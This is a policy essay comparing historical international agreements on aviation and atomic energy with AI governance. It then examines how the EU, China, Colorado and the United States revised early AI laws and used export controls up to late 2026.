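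The Havana Convention of 1928, signed by the United States and 20 other countries of the Americas, was a more serious rival. It followed the Paris principles, including each state's control of its airspace, but had no technical annexes and no permanent body. Each country regulated aircraft by its own laws. According to ICAO's *1928*, this gave governments flexibility, but it caused some confusion in practice, and so did having two sets of rules. Most airlines flew within a single continent, so the confusion was probably tolerable until long-distance flying grew.

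In December 1944, governments expecting that growth signed a convention in Chicago that replaced both earlier conventions. Its draft annexes expanded the ones the Paris commission had written, and ICAO later took over the commission's assets and some of its staff. The technical work of 1910 was therefore rewritten twice but survives in the system airlines use today.

The Chicago conference did not settle who could fly where and at what price. The American Historical Association gives the example of a flight from New York to Calcutta. Without the "fifth freedom", the airline could not pick up new passengers along the way to replace those who got off, and long routes lost money unless a government subsidised them. The United States, which had the most aircraft, wanted "freedom in the air", while Britain wanted "order in the air". *Back to the Future*, published by the international federation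 of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), reports that Roosevelt and Churchill both considered the conference a failure because the two countries could not agree on routes and market shares. Britain and the United States made a separate deal in Bermuda in February 1946. President Truman welcomed it because it put no controls on how often airlines could fly (Truman Library, 1946). Other countries used it as a model for their own bilateral deals.

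Attempts to control military aviation were less successful. Between the wars, British and American internationalists wanted to take air power away from governments and create an international air force. *The Economist* called the case for internationalisation "overwhelming" in 1933, according to Chesterman's review of a history of these plans by Waqar Zaidi. The UN Charter contained a weaker provision for countries to lend forces to the Security Council by special agreement, and no country has ever concluded one. Civil and military aviation relied on much the same technology, and both had able people drafting plans. The difference in results suggests that military value mattered more than the quality of the early work.

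### Atomic energy

Atomic energy is the strongest evidence against the idea that good early research leads to agreement. In 1944, a year before the first atomic bomb test, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about international control. That September, two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union did so in five.

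The best of this work came in March 1946 from a board of consultants to a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. David Lilienthal chaired the board and J. Robert Oppenheimer was its leading physicist. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) asked what would make a ban on atomic weapons credible. Like most people at the time, the consultants started out favouring inspection, but they unanimously concluded that inspection alone would not work.

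The consultants' main reason was that building a power plant and building a bomb require largely the same steps. If countries could take those steps themselves, only their promises would prevent them from turning a legal programme into an illegal one, and each would suspect the others. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the engineers they watched, because they could not look for a factory if they had never heard of its design. One type of uranium plant would need about 300 inspectors. The consultants doubted that good scientists would take the job, which offered a "motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

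The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run every dangerous activity itself, while national governments and companies could do the rest. Inspectors would no longer have to judge what a country intended to do with a plant, because any national plant for dangerous activities would be a violation. The authority would spread its facilities around the world so that no country would gain a great advantage if the system collapsed and governments seized those on their soil.

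The plan was workable in theory because the problem had what the consultants called definable boundaries. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so whoever controlled uranium controlled the technology. The consultants wrongly thought that engineers could "denature" nuclear fuel to make it useless for bombs, and they saw no prospect of reproducing the sun's fusion reactions on earth, though the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. But hydrogen bombs need an ordinary atomic explosion to set them off, so controlling uranium would still have been enough.

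President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch changed the plan so that violators would face swift punishment, no country could use its Security Council veto on atomic matters, and the process would start with a survey of Soviet resources. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium and the secrecy of its research, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered with a treaty that would ban atomic weapons, require existing ones to be destroyed within three months, and leave penalties to each country's own law. In December 1946, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

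Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared American industry to an automobile and Soviet industry to an oxcart. Zaidi and Dafoe think any of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail. They also warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, so this judgement rests on uneven evidence.

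National lawmaking made international control of atomic energy harder to achieve, which supports the argument for coordination. Congress was debating the Atomic Energy Act at the same time as the international plan was under discussion. Scientists spent their energy on the dispute over whether soldiers or civilians should run the American programme, and had less left for the international plan. The dispute also divided politicians' views of international control along party lines. The Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, then restricted what the United States could share, even with Britain. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the divisions might have been milder if Congress had taken up the domestic law later, which is plausible, though the delay would not have changed Stalin's mind.

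An arms race followed. The two countries had fewer than 20 bombs between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

Governments eventually reached more modest agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear power and check that countries did not divert it to weapons. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return the others promised help with civilian technology and talks on disarmament. By then five countries had tested a bomb, and the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the number down.

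These agreements used only part of the 1946 work. IAEA inspectors keep accounts of uranium and plutonium, which follows from the consultants' insight that the material is what needs watching. But countries kept their own enrichment plants and reactors, and the agency relies on inspection, which the consultants had rejected. Their warning proved sound after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had run a large secret weapons programme that routine inspections had missed. The agency then obtained wider powers in countries that agreed to them. In 2019 it also took delivery of fuel for its own uranium bank in Kazakhstan, a small version of the international supply that the consultants had wanted.

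Nuclear weapons have still spread less than people feared. Stafford and Trager (2022) write in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft on technology races, that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have. They attribute this partly to civilian nuclear assistance and to alliances that protect countries without nuclear weapons. Critics reply that the same assistance has brought some countries closer to building a weapon.

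### What made agreement possible, and how far AI compares

In 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence", and the UN Secretary-General supported the idea. Others preferred a body like ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The two agencies grew out of very different circumstances, and AI's situation resembles each in some ways.

Agreement came most easily where every government lost something by acting alone. An airline can't fly to a country that rejects its pilots' licences, and a bank can't serve customers abroad if their data can't leave their country. In 1946 neither great power saw much to gain from an agreement on atomic energy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later created a gain by offering technology in return for restraint, and Stafford and Trager ask whether the same trade could work for AI. In their model, a leader shares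 some discoveries with a laggard, who gives up the most dangerous line of research in return. Paying the laggard would work less well, because it would expect the payments to stop once the leader was far enough ahead. Shared knowledge would keep the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheated.

When the prize for winning is large, a bargain is possible in the model only if the gap between leader and laggard is moderate. A leader has no reason to share with a laggard too far behind to be a threat, while a laggard close behind may prefer to try to win. American officials in 1946 believed they were far ahead, which helps explain how little they offered. The model's main weakness for AI is that it treats each country as a single player. Private companies make most of the discoveries, and a government would have to compel or pay them to share with a foreign rival.

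Having few leading states helps less than one might expect, because it makes bargaining simpler but also gives each state a veto in practice, as the Soviet Union had in 1946. Only two countries mattered that year and they failed to agree, while a dozen delegations succeeded in drafting the Paris Convention. Small numbers helped more in 1968, when the two leaders wanted the same thing from every other country. A few countries also lead in AI, but Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the barriers to entry are lower than for nuclear weapons, and that AI already has great economic value in many fields. Governments in the 1940s owned their nuclear programmes and could have closed them, whereas a deal on AI would require governments to restrain companies that voters and investors depend on.

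Terms also have to be verifiable, at least when a country could gain a lot by cheating. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) identifies two features of a technology that affect verification. The first is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. If they are hard to distinguish, inspectors have to look much more closely. The second is how widely the technology is used in a country's armed forces and economy. If its use is widespread, close inspection exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement.

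Suppose a government will disarm only if inspectors would catch a cheating rival 80 percent of the time, and the rival will give up at most 4 units of secrecy. If every 10 percentage points of detection require giving up 1 unit, the rival will accept only inspections that catch cheating at most 40 percent of the time, and no deal is possible. If every 10 points require 0.5 units or less, a deal is possible. Zaidi and Dafoe think the United States and the Soviet Union were in the first situation. They find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have satisfied the United States without seeming an existential threat to the Soviet Union.

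Scholars disagree somewhat about how AI compares with earlier technologies. Chesterman stresses that nuclear energy depends on specific materials found in few places, while AI is an "amorphous" term for techniques that are hard to contain. Zaidi and Dafoe also think nuclear developments are easier to verify. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, uses Vaynman and Volpe's ideas to place the computers that train the most advanced models between nuclear technology and biotechnology. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the treaty banning such weapons still has no standing system of inspection. Inspectors can at least find a cluster of thousands of advanced chips, but they would have more trouble establishing what it was computing, and the answer could expose a company's most valuable secrets. Chips are therefore AI's closest equivalent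 to uranium, but the comparison is weak because so many harmless products also need them.

Military value was the main factor in whether early agreement prevented divergence. Governments agreed on rules for civil aircraft but kept control of their air forces. Europe and the United States accepted similar principles for companies' use of data but disagreed about its use by intelligence agencies. Armies and spies can often use the same AI models as hospitals. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, whereas they see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. More hopefully, they judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other and had less directly opposed interests than in 1946. That judgment looks optimistic after the export controls and trade disputes since then.

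Negotiators could still divide AI into separate issues, as their predecessors did with aviation. Formats for incident reports and methods for testing commercial models resemble certificates of airworthiness, since countries gain from sharing them and give up little security by doing so. Limits on training the most capable systems are much more like controls on uranium. Governments are unlikely to accept these limits until someone designs inspections that rivals can tolerate. Researchers can work on such inspections before there is a treaty.

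## How governments have competed over AI rules and revised them

Governments changed several of the first broad AI laws soon after making them. China followed its 2022 rules on synthetic media with new ones within nine months. Colorado replaced its 2024 law before that law took effect, and the EU amended its AI Act two years after it entered into force. These revisions would be good evidence that a regulatory arms race produces bad law if governments had rushed the laws to beat each other. But governments may also revise a law because a new product was unexpected, companies lobbied against the law, or nobody had written the technical standards it relied on.

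### The EU's wish to be first

EU officials wanted to be the first to regulate AI. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation within 100 days of becoming Commission president in 2019. When negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the commissioner Thierry Breton celebrated the EU as the "very first continent" with clear rules for AI. Neuillé (2025) argues in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation* that governments that are behind in the technology itself, such as China and especially the EU, are the most tempted to write rules that other countries will copy.

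However, the EU did not act as if it were in a race. The Commission published a white paper in 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. No rival was close to passing a comparable law. Negotiators hurried at the end because of the European Parliament election in June 2024. The EU also had an internal reason to legislate, since its members might otherwise have written 27 different laws. It would probably have passed something similar even without competition from the United States and China.

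The EU AI Act's best-known gap concerned general-purpose models. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended use, so exam-marking software counted as high-risk and a spam filter did not. A model that can both write poems and screen job applicants has no single intended use, so it had no obvious place in the scheme.

Early timing only partly explains why the EU's proposed AI Act of April 2021 lacked specific rules for general-purpose models, because OpenAI had released GPT-3 in June 2020. In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Slovenia was chairing the talks between member states and drafted text that mainly exempted general-purpose systems. By December 2022 the member states wanted to apply some of the high-risk duties to these systems, and in June 2023 the Parliament voted for separate duties on their developers. France, Germany and Italy then tried to replace the duties with codes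 of conduct. France and Germany had promising AI start-ups to protect. The final compromise required documentation from most developers of general-purpose models and placed further duties on developers of the most powerful ones.

The Commission could have known in 2021 that general-purpose models were coming, but it could hardly have predicted that a chatbot would have 100 million users within two years. If the Commission had waited until 2023, its proposal would have covered chatbots from the start, but it might have neglected AI agents, which act on a user's behalf and became common only later.

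### Standards that came late

The EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law the Commission proposed in November 2025. It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act, meant to reduce the burden on companies and fix acknowledged problems in applying the Act. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to start.

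Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, 16 months later than planned. For AI built into products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay is partly meant to ensure that companies have the necessary standards and guidelines before the duties apply. For example, the Act requires training data to be sufficiently representative, and a standard would give engineers a way to check this.

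In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. A law passed in 2028 would have had the same problem if legislators had again fixed a starting date before the standards were finished, so the problem had little to do with how early the EU regulated AI. Under the Commission's first version of the Omnibus, the duties would have applied once the standards were ready, with a final date in case they never were. The Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, so companies could face the same problem again in December 2027.

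### China's rules before and after ChatGPT

China's rules on "deep synthesis" are dated 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Deep synthesis is China's term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. Neuillé treats the episode as a warning about racing to regulate. China wanted to be an early leader and required providers to label synthetic content, but the technology changed so quickly that even the rules' terminology became obsolete. In July 2023, regulators issued new measures that used the term "generative AI" instead, and these took effect that August.

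The 2022 rules covered chatbots, because they listed question-and-answer dialogue among the techniques they regulated. The 2023 measures also refer back to them for the labelling of images and video, so it is too strong to call them obsolete. But they lacked duties suited to a product that millions of people would question about anything, including politics, and that its developers had trained on much of the internet. The regulators could not have foreseen such a product when they published their first draft in early 2022. This is probably the clearest defect caused by timing in any early AI law, and the regulators repaired it in less than a year.

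China also had its own reasons to regulate. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) traces the rules of 2021, 2022 and 2023 to the Chinese academics, officials and journalists who shaped them, and finds that controlling information was a central goal. The Communist Party would have wanted to control what chatbots said whether or not the EU was writing a law, though it may also have welcomed being early.

China has continued to add narrow rules as products appear. In July 2026 it introduced three sets, covering AI ethics, agents and chatbots that imitate people. The lawyer Sarah Zhao notes in *China's new AI rules* that open-source agents had been spreading quickly in China since late 2025, so the rules came well under a year later. Chinese agencies can act this quickly because they don't have to take each rule through a legislature, but this also means that few people outside the government can stop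 a bad rule.

### Who copied the EU

EU officials hoped that being first to regulate AI would bring them influence, and Smuha's account of how rules spread would predict that other countries would adopt laws similar to those of such a large market. Some did. South Korea passed a law in December 2024 with special duties for "high-impact" AI, Vietnam passed one a year later that sorts AI by risk, and Brazil's Senate approved a similar bill. But a broadly similar Canadian bill died in January 2025 when Parliament was suspended. Japan's law of May 2025 promotes AI and has no penalties. Britain put off its AI bill, partly because ministers feared that prescriptive rules would scare off investment, as Abiri reports.

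Countries that followed the EU often borrowed its categories but were less strict. South Korea's highest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, while the EU can fine a company up to 7 percent of its worldwide turnover for a banned practice. The similarity between these countries' laws and the EU's is also weak evidence of copying, because several of them had been discussing AI bills for years. Neither the United States nor China adopted the EU's approach.

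Among the American states, Colorado came closest to the EU's approach. Its 2024 law regulated "high-risk" AI systems in much the same way, according to the National Law Review. Developers and users of these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how the software treats people. Employers, banks and others using the systems also had to run risk management programmes and carry out yearly impact assessments.

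The requirements in Colorado's original AI law never applied. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with "reservations" and asked for changes. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts how legislators failed to amend it in their 2025 session and agreed only to delay it in a special session that summer. In May 2026 they replaced it with SB 189, which was signed less than two weeks after it was introduced. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House.

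Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) report in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* that the amendment removed the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. From January 2027, companies must instead tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, such as a loan or a job. If the decision goes against the person, the company must explain the software's role, and the person may correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that many of the industries most likely to use such software are exempt.

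Colorado's new law is weaker than the old one but broader in at least one way. The old law applied to AI systems that draw inferences from their inputs, in line with the OECD's definition. The new law drops that requirement, so according to Marmor and colleagues it could cover a program that only checks whether an answer falls within an accepted range. Colorado has therefore moved away from the shared definition of AI, the one part of AI law on which the EU, the OECD and several legislatures had agreed.

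The state has also repeated a European mistake by requiring its attorney general to adopt rules explaining what companies must disclose only by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin. If the rules arrive at the last moment, companies will have no time to use them. Stern's work on medical devices suggests that a lack of such guidance can matter more than the novelty of the technology.

### Pressure to weaken the rules

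Colorado's legislators were also under pressure from Washington. In an executive order of December 2025, President Trump singled out the state's law as "excessive State regulation" and told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn the law, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The replacement law removed many of the disputed provisions. But Polis's doubts and the first attempts at amendment came well before the executive order, so federal pressure probably helped to end a law that was already in trouble.

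The administration's allies in Congress had tried to ban state regulation of AI for ten years. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, after supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. California and New York passed their laws on advanced models later that year.

Competition with China was a prominent argument for blocking the state laws. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style regulation. Abiri quotes a 2025 submission in which OpenAI said a patchwork of state rules risked "undermining America's leadership position". But companies have a commercial reason to prefer one federal law to fifty state ones, and would surely have asked for it even if China had no AI industry. The argument about China may have made their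 request more persuasive without being the reason for it.

The EU called its easing of the AI rules "simplification", a word that appears in the Omnibus's full title. The Omnibus did ease some rules, and a person whom a biased program rejects for a job in the spring of 2027 will have to rely on older discrimination and privacy laws. But it doesn't look like a race to the bottom, because it also added two banned practices to the original eight and didn't withdraw any duty already in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, and *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says that the Act still bases duties on risk.

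China also eased its rules. The draft of its generative AI measures would have required all such services to get approval before launch and held providers to an unrealistic standard of accuracy. The final version in July 2023 dropped both requirements. It still required providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to undergo security assessments if their services could influence public opinion. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, thinks China's lenient approach could give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

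The EU, China and the American federal government have all weakened or tried to weaken AI rules, and all three have worried about competitiveness. Colorado and Britain did much the same. But these changes did not follow the sequence that defines a race to the bottom, in which one government cuts a protection and a rival responds by cutting one of its own. China softened its measures two years before the Trump administration's campaign against state laws, and the missing standards are enough to explain the EU's delay, though American pressure may have made that delay easier to agree on.

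The United States then changed direction, and by the summer of 2026 the administration that had opposed licensing was approving the release of individual models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the president, points out that the Biden order he had revoked as dangerous contained much less regulation than these approvals. The change came after Anthropic announced in April what its Mythos model could do to computer systems. The administration seems to have worried more about a visible danger than about falling behind, at least for a time.

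### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

Abiri calls the reasoning behind deregulation the "Regulation Sacrifice". A government gives up oversight now to gain a lead in AI and expects to impose rules later from a position of strength. This makes sense only if the lead lasts, oversight slows companies enough to matter, and being first makes the country safer. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false.

The lead has to last because the risks of weak oversight may be permanent. American and Chinese models drew close in 2024, even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion in private investment that year, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes this to falling costs, the open release of many models, and researchers taking their knowledge with them when they change jobs.

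Suppose a country that drops its safeguards loses 2 from accidents and misuse but gets ahead of a rival that keeps its own. For each year of the lead, the leader gains 4 and the rival loses 4. If both drop their safeguards, neither leads and both lose 2. The table shows the result for the country making the choice.

| How long a lead lasts | The country's choice | Rival keeps safeguards | Rival drops safeguards |
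|---|---|---|---|
| One year | Keep | 0 | −4 |
| One year | Drop | +2 | −2 |
| Three months | Keep | 0 | −1 |
| Three months | Drop | −1 | −2 |

Whether a country does better by keeping or dropping its safeguards depends on how long a lead lasts, and the better choice changes at six months. When a lead lasts a year, each country does better by dropping its safeguards whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had kept them. Only an agreement would let them avoid that outcome. When a lead lasts three months, each does better by keeping its safeguards, even if the other doesn't.

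Abiri's claim that leads are short is in tension with the title *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which suggests that governments are trapped. If leads are short, governments are making a mistake by deregulating, and any of them could stop without waiting for a treaty. They would still be trapped if a lead of even a few months were extremely valuable, as it might be if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The same is true if a country can keep renewing its lead, so that rivals match each model within months but never catch up. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that chip controls have so far helped to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, although Chinese companies are finding ways to narrow the gap.

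Abiri's evidence that oversight causes little delay comes mostly from other industries. British financial companies that tested products in a sandbox, under a regulator's supervision, got authorisation 40 percent faster than usual. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to about 9.9 months in recent years. A review of 58 studies found that environmental rules tend to encourage innovation.

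These examples show that regulators can be quick, but they don't show that rules impose no burden. Companies that do well in a sandbox may have been better companies to begin with. The FDA became faster after Congress let it charge drug makers fees and hire more reviewers. That supports staffing agencies well, but it is little evidence of whether drug makers would have been slower or faster without review. Abiri also describes how IBM shortened its data checks by more than half by adopting common standards, but IBM was improving its own procedures rather than complying with a law. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules are expensive. By one estimate, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis cost banks more than $50 billion a year, and small banks suffered most.

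China provides better evidence because it has regulated chatbots since 2023. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot Ernie for about six months while officials assessed it. Once the paperwork was standardised, later models were cleared within weeks, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. As with the medical devices Stern studied, the pioneer faced most of the delay. A six-month wait is a serious setback for a company in a fast-moving field. China still produced some of the world's best models, though nobody can tell whether they would have been better without the delay.

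Opponents of early rules reply that regulation has already harmed Europe. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, blames European technology regulation for delayed products, lost investment and poorly served consumers. It recommends standards that practitioners develop from experience, arguing that these would adapt better and do less to protect large companies from new competitors.

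Apple and Meta held back AI products in Europe in 2024, before the AI Act had entered into force. Apple blamed the EU's competition law for digital markets, while Meta's main difficulty was with privacy law. These delays are good evidence that European rules can delay products, but poor evidence against the AI Act itself. On investment, Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who argues that Europe's weakness in technology owes much more to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration policy than to digital regulation. She may well be right about the past twenty years, but the AI Act could still make that weakness somewhat worse.

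The critics have a stronger case when they argue that early rules can target the wrong things. The EU's 2021 draft neglected general-purpose models, and Colorado's legislators abandoned the core of their law by an almost unanimous vote. Abiri defends well-designed regulation but doesn't really address the problem that governments writing rules early may not know what a good design is.

### Export controls as weapons

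Export controls are designed to deny something to foreigners, so they are a natural place to look for rules meant to harm a rival country. The American order of June 2026 against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models fits that description less well than its legal form suggests. Brennan Center (2026) calls it a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable. It applied to British and Japanese users as much as to Chinese ones, and in practice it cut off Americans too. It also withdrew the country's best product, which is not usually how a government trying to hurt China would begin. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American releases could help Chinese companies win in foreign markets.

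The motive for the controls may have been domestic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* traces the suspected retaliation against Anthropic to the company's insistence on limiting military use of its models, after which the Defense Department tried to label it a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress also suspects retaliation but says the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them.

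OpenAI's case gives some support to the official explanation. The company had no comparable feud with the administration, but it also limited a release at the government's request, and it reportedly did not get permission to offer GPT-5.6 to everyone until 8 July. Officials therefore seem to have been worried about powerful models in general, whatever else they felt about Anthropic. Rivalry between states had little to do with either case.

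Writers at Just Security argued that the president's June order could not have created a licensing system, because it relied on no statute that allowed one, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. The Commerce Department instead used export-control law and got much of the effect of licensing. The voluntary framework that followed was still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments. Nobody can judge whether an unpublished framework is well aimed, and other countries cannot align their rules with it.

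China's clearest use of AI export rules as a weapon came in 2020. That August, President Trump signed an order banning transactions with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* recounts that three weeks later China added several AI technologies to its list of restricted exports, including personalised recommendation, the technology for which TikTok is best known. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to sell that technology abroad. China seems very unlikely to have made the change that month without the American order.

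The proposal of 16 October 2026 is broader, and its motive is less clear. It would add 40 technologies to the list, 23 of them in AI. According to the state newspaper Global Times (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026), 14 of the 40 would be banned from export and 26 restricted. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, as well as the design of some advanced AI chips.

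The controls would still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and would not cover technology that developers have already published. Open-source exports would get a simpler licence. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, before the consultation closed on 15 November. 上游新闻's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a Chinese state-media commentary on the supposed "AI ban", reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered without difficulty.

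China's commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Governments usually describe such changes this way. The ministry also wants to prevent misuse of AI, such as systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own, and AsiaOne reports that Beijing had been worried by what Anthropic's Mythos could do. That concern is plausible, since Washington had reacted to the same model. But the timing is also consistent with rivalry. In July, the Sinica Podcast's *Trivium China Podcast* described Beijing moving to limit the spread of Chinese open models abroad while Washington moved to limit their spread in the United States.

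The proposal would do little immediate damage. Its licensing system would make it useful as a weapon, because officials could approve exports while relations are good and refuse them during a dispute, as China did with rare earths in 2025. The best evidence of the motive will be how the ministry treats applications after the next American sanctions.

Export controls are the part of AI law where governments have most clearly reacted to each other, but the two governments have cooperated on some other subjects. A month before the Chinese proposal, they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They have also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

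### Why the early laws needed changing

Being early caused some of the defects in these laws, but usually together with something else.

| Law | What changed | Due to timing | Due to other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's deep-synthesis rules, 2022 | New measures for generative AI in 2023 | Regulators didn't foresee mass use of chatbots | Little |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties added during negotiations | The draft came before ChatGPT | A scheme based on intended use; governments protecting start-ups |
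| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties delayed by 12 to 16 months | Little | Late standards; fixed starting dates; pressure for simplification |
| Colorado's AI law, 2024 | Replaced before it took effect | The state stood alone and became a target | Broad duties; industry opposition; federal pressure |

Colorado struggled more because its law was politically exposed than because its legislators knew too little. They wanted to prevent discrimination by software, which researchers had studied for years. But theirs was the first American law of its kind, so opponents could concentrate on it. If ten states had passed similar laws in the same year, the executive order and the lawsuit would have had ten targets, and companies might have found it cheaper to comply.

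Later laws have had some of the same problems. South Korea's took effect in January 2026, but the government suspended fines for at least a year to give companies time to adjust, similar to what the EU did. California's SB 53 had an easier start because it applies only to large developers and requires documents that many of them already wrote. Its narrow drafting helped as much as its later timing. China's July 2026 rules also cover particular products, which regulators could see in use before writing the rules.

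The comparison is unfair to the early laws in one respect. Some later laws may look better because nobody has yet had time to find their flaws. The EU and Colorado each had about two years to discover their mistakes, while SB 53 had been in force for only eleven months by December 2026.

Whether the early laws would have worked is also unknown, because neither the EU's high-risk duties nor Colorado's duty of care has ever applied. There are no figures on biased decisions prevented or on what companies spent on full compliance, so both sides still argue from predictions. Colorado's notices and human reviews begin in January 2027, eleven months before the EU's delayed duties. If the state publishes how often people ask for a review and how often the reviewer changes the decision, legislators elsewhere will have their first real figures on a rule of this kind.
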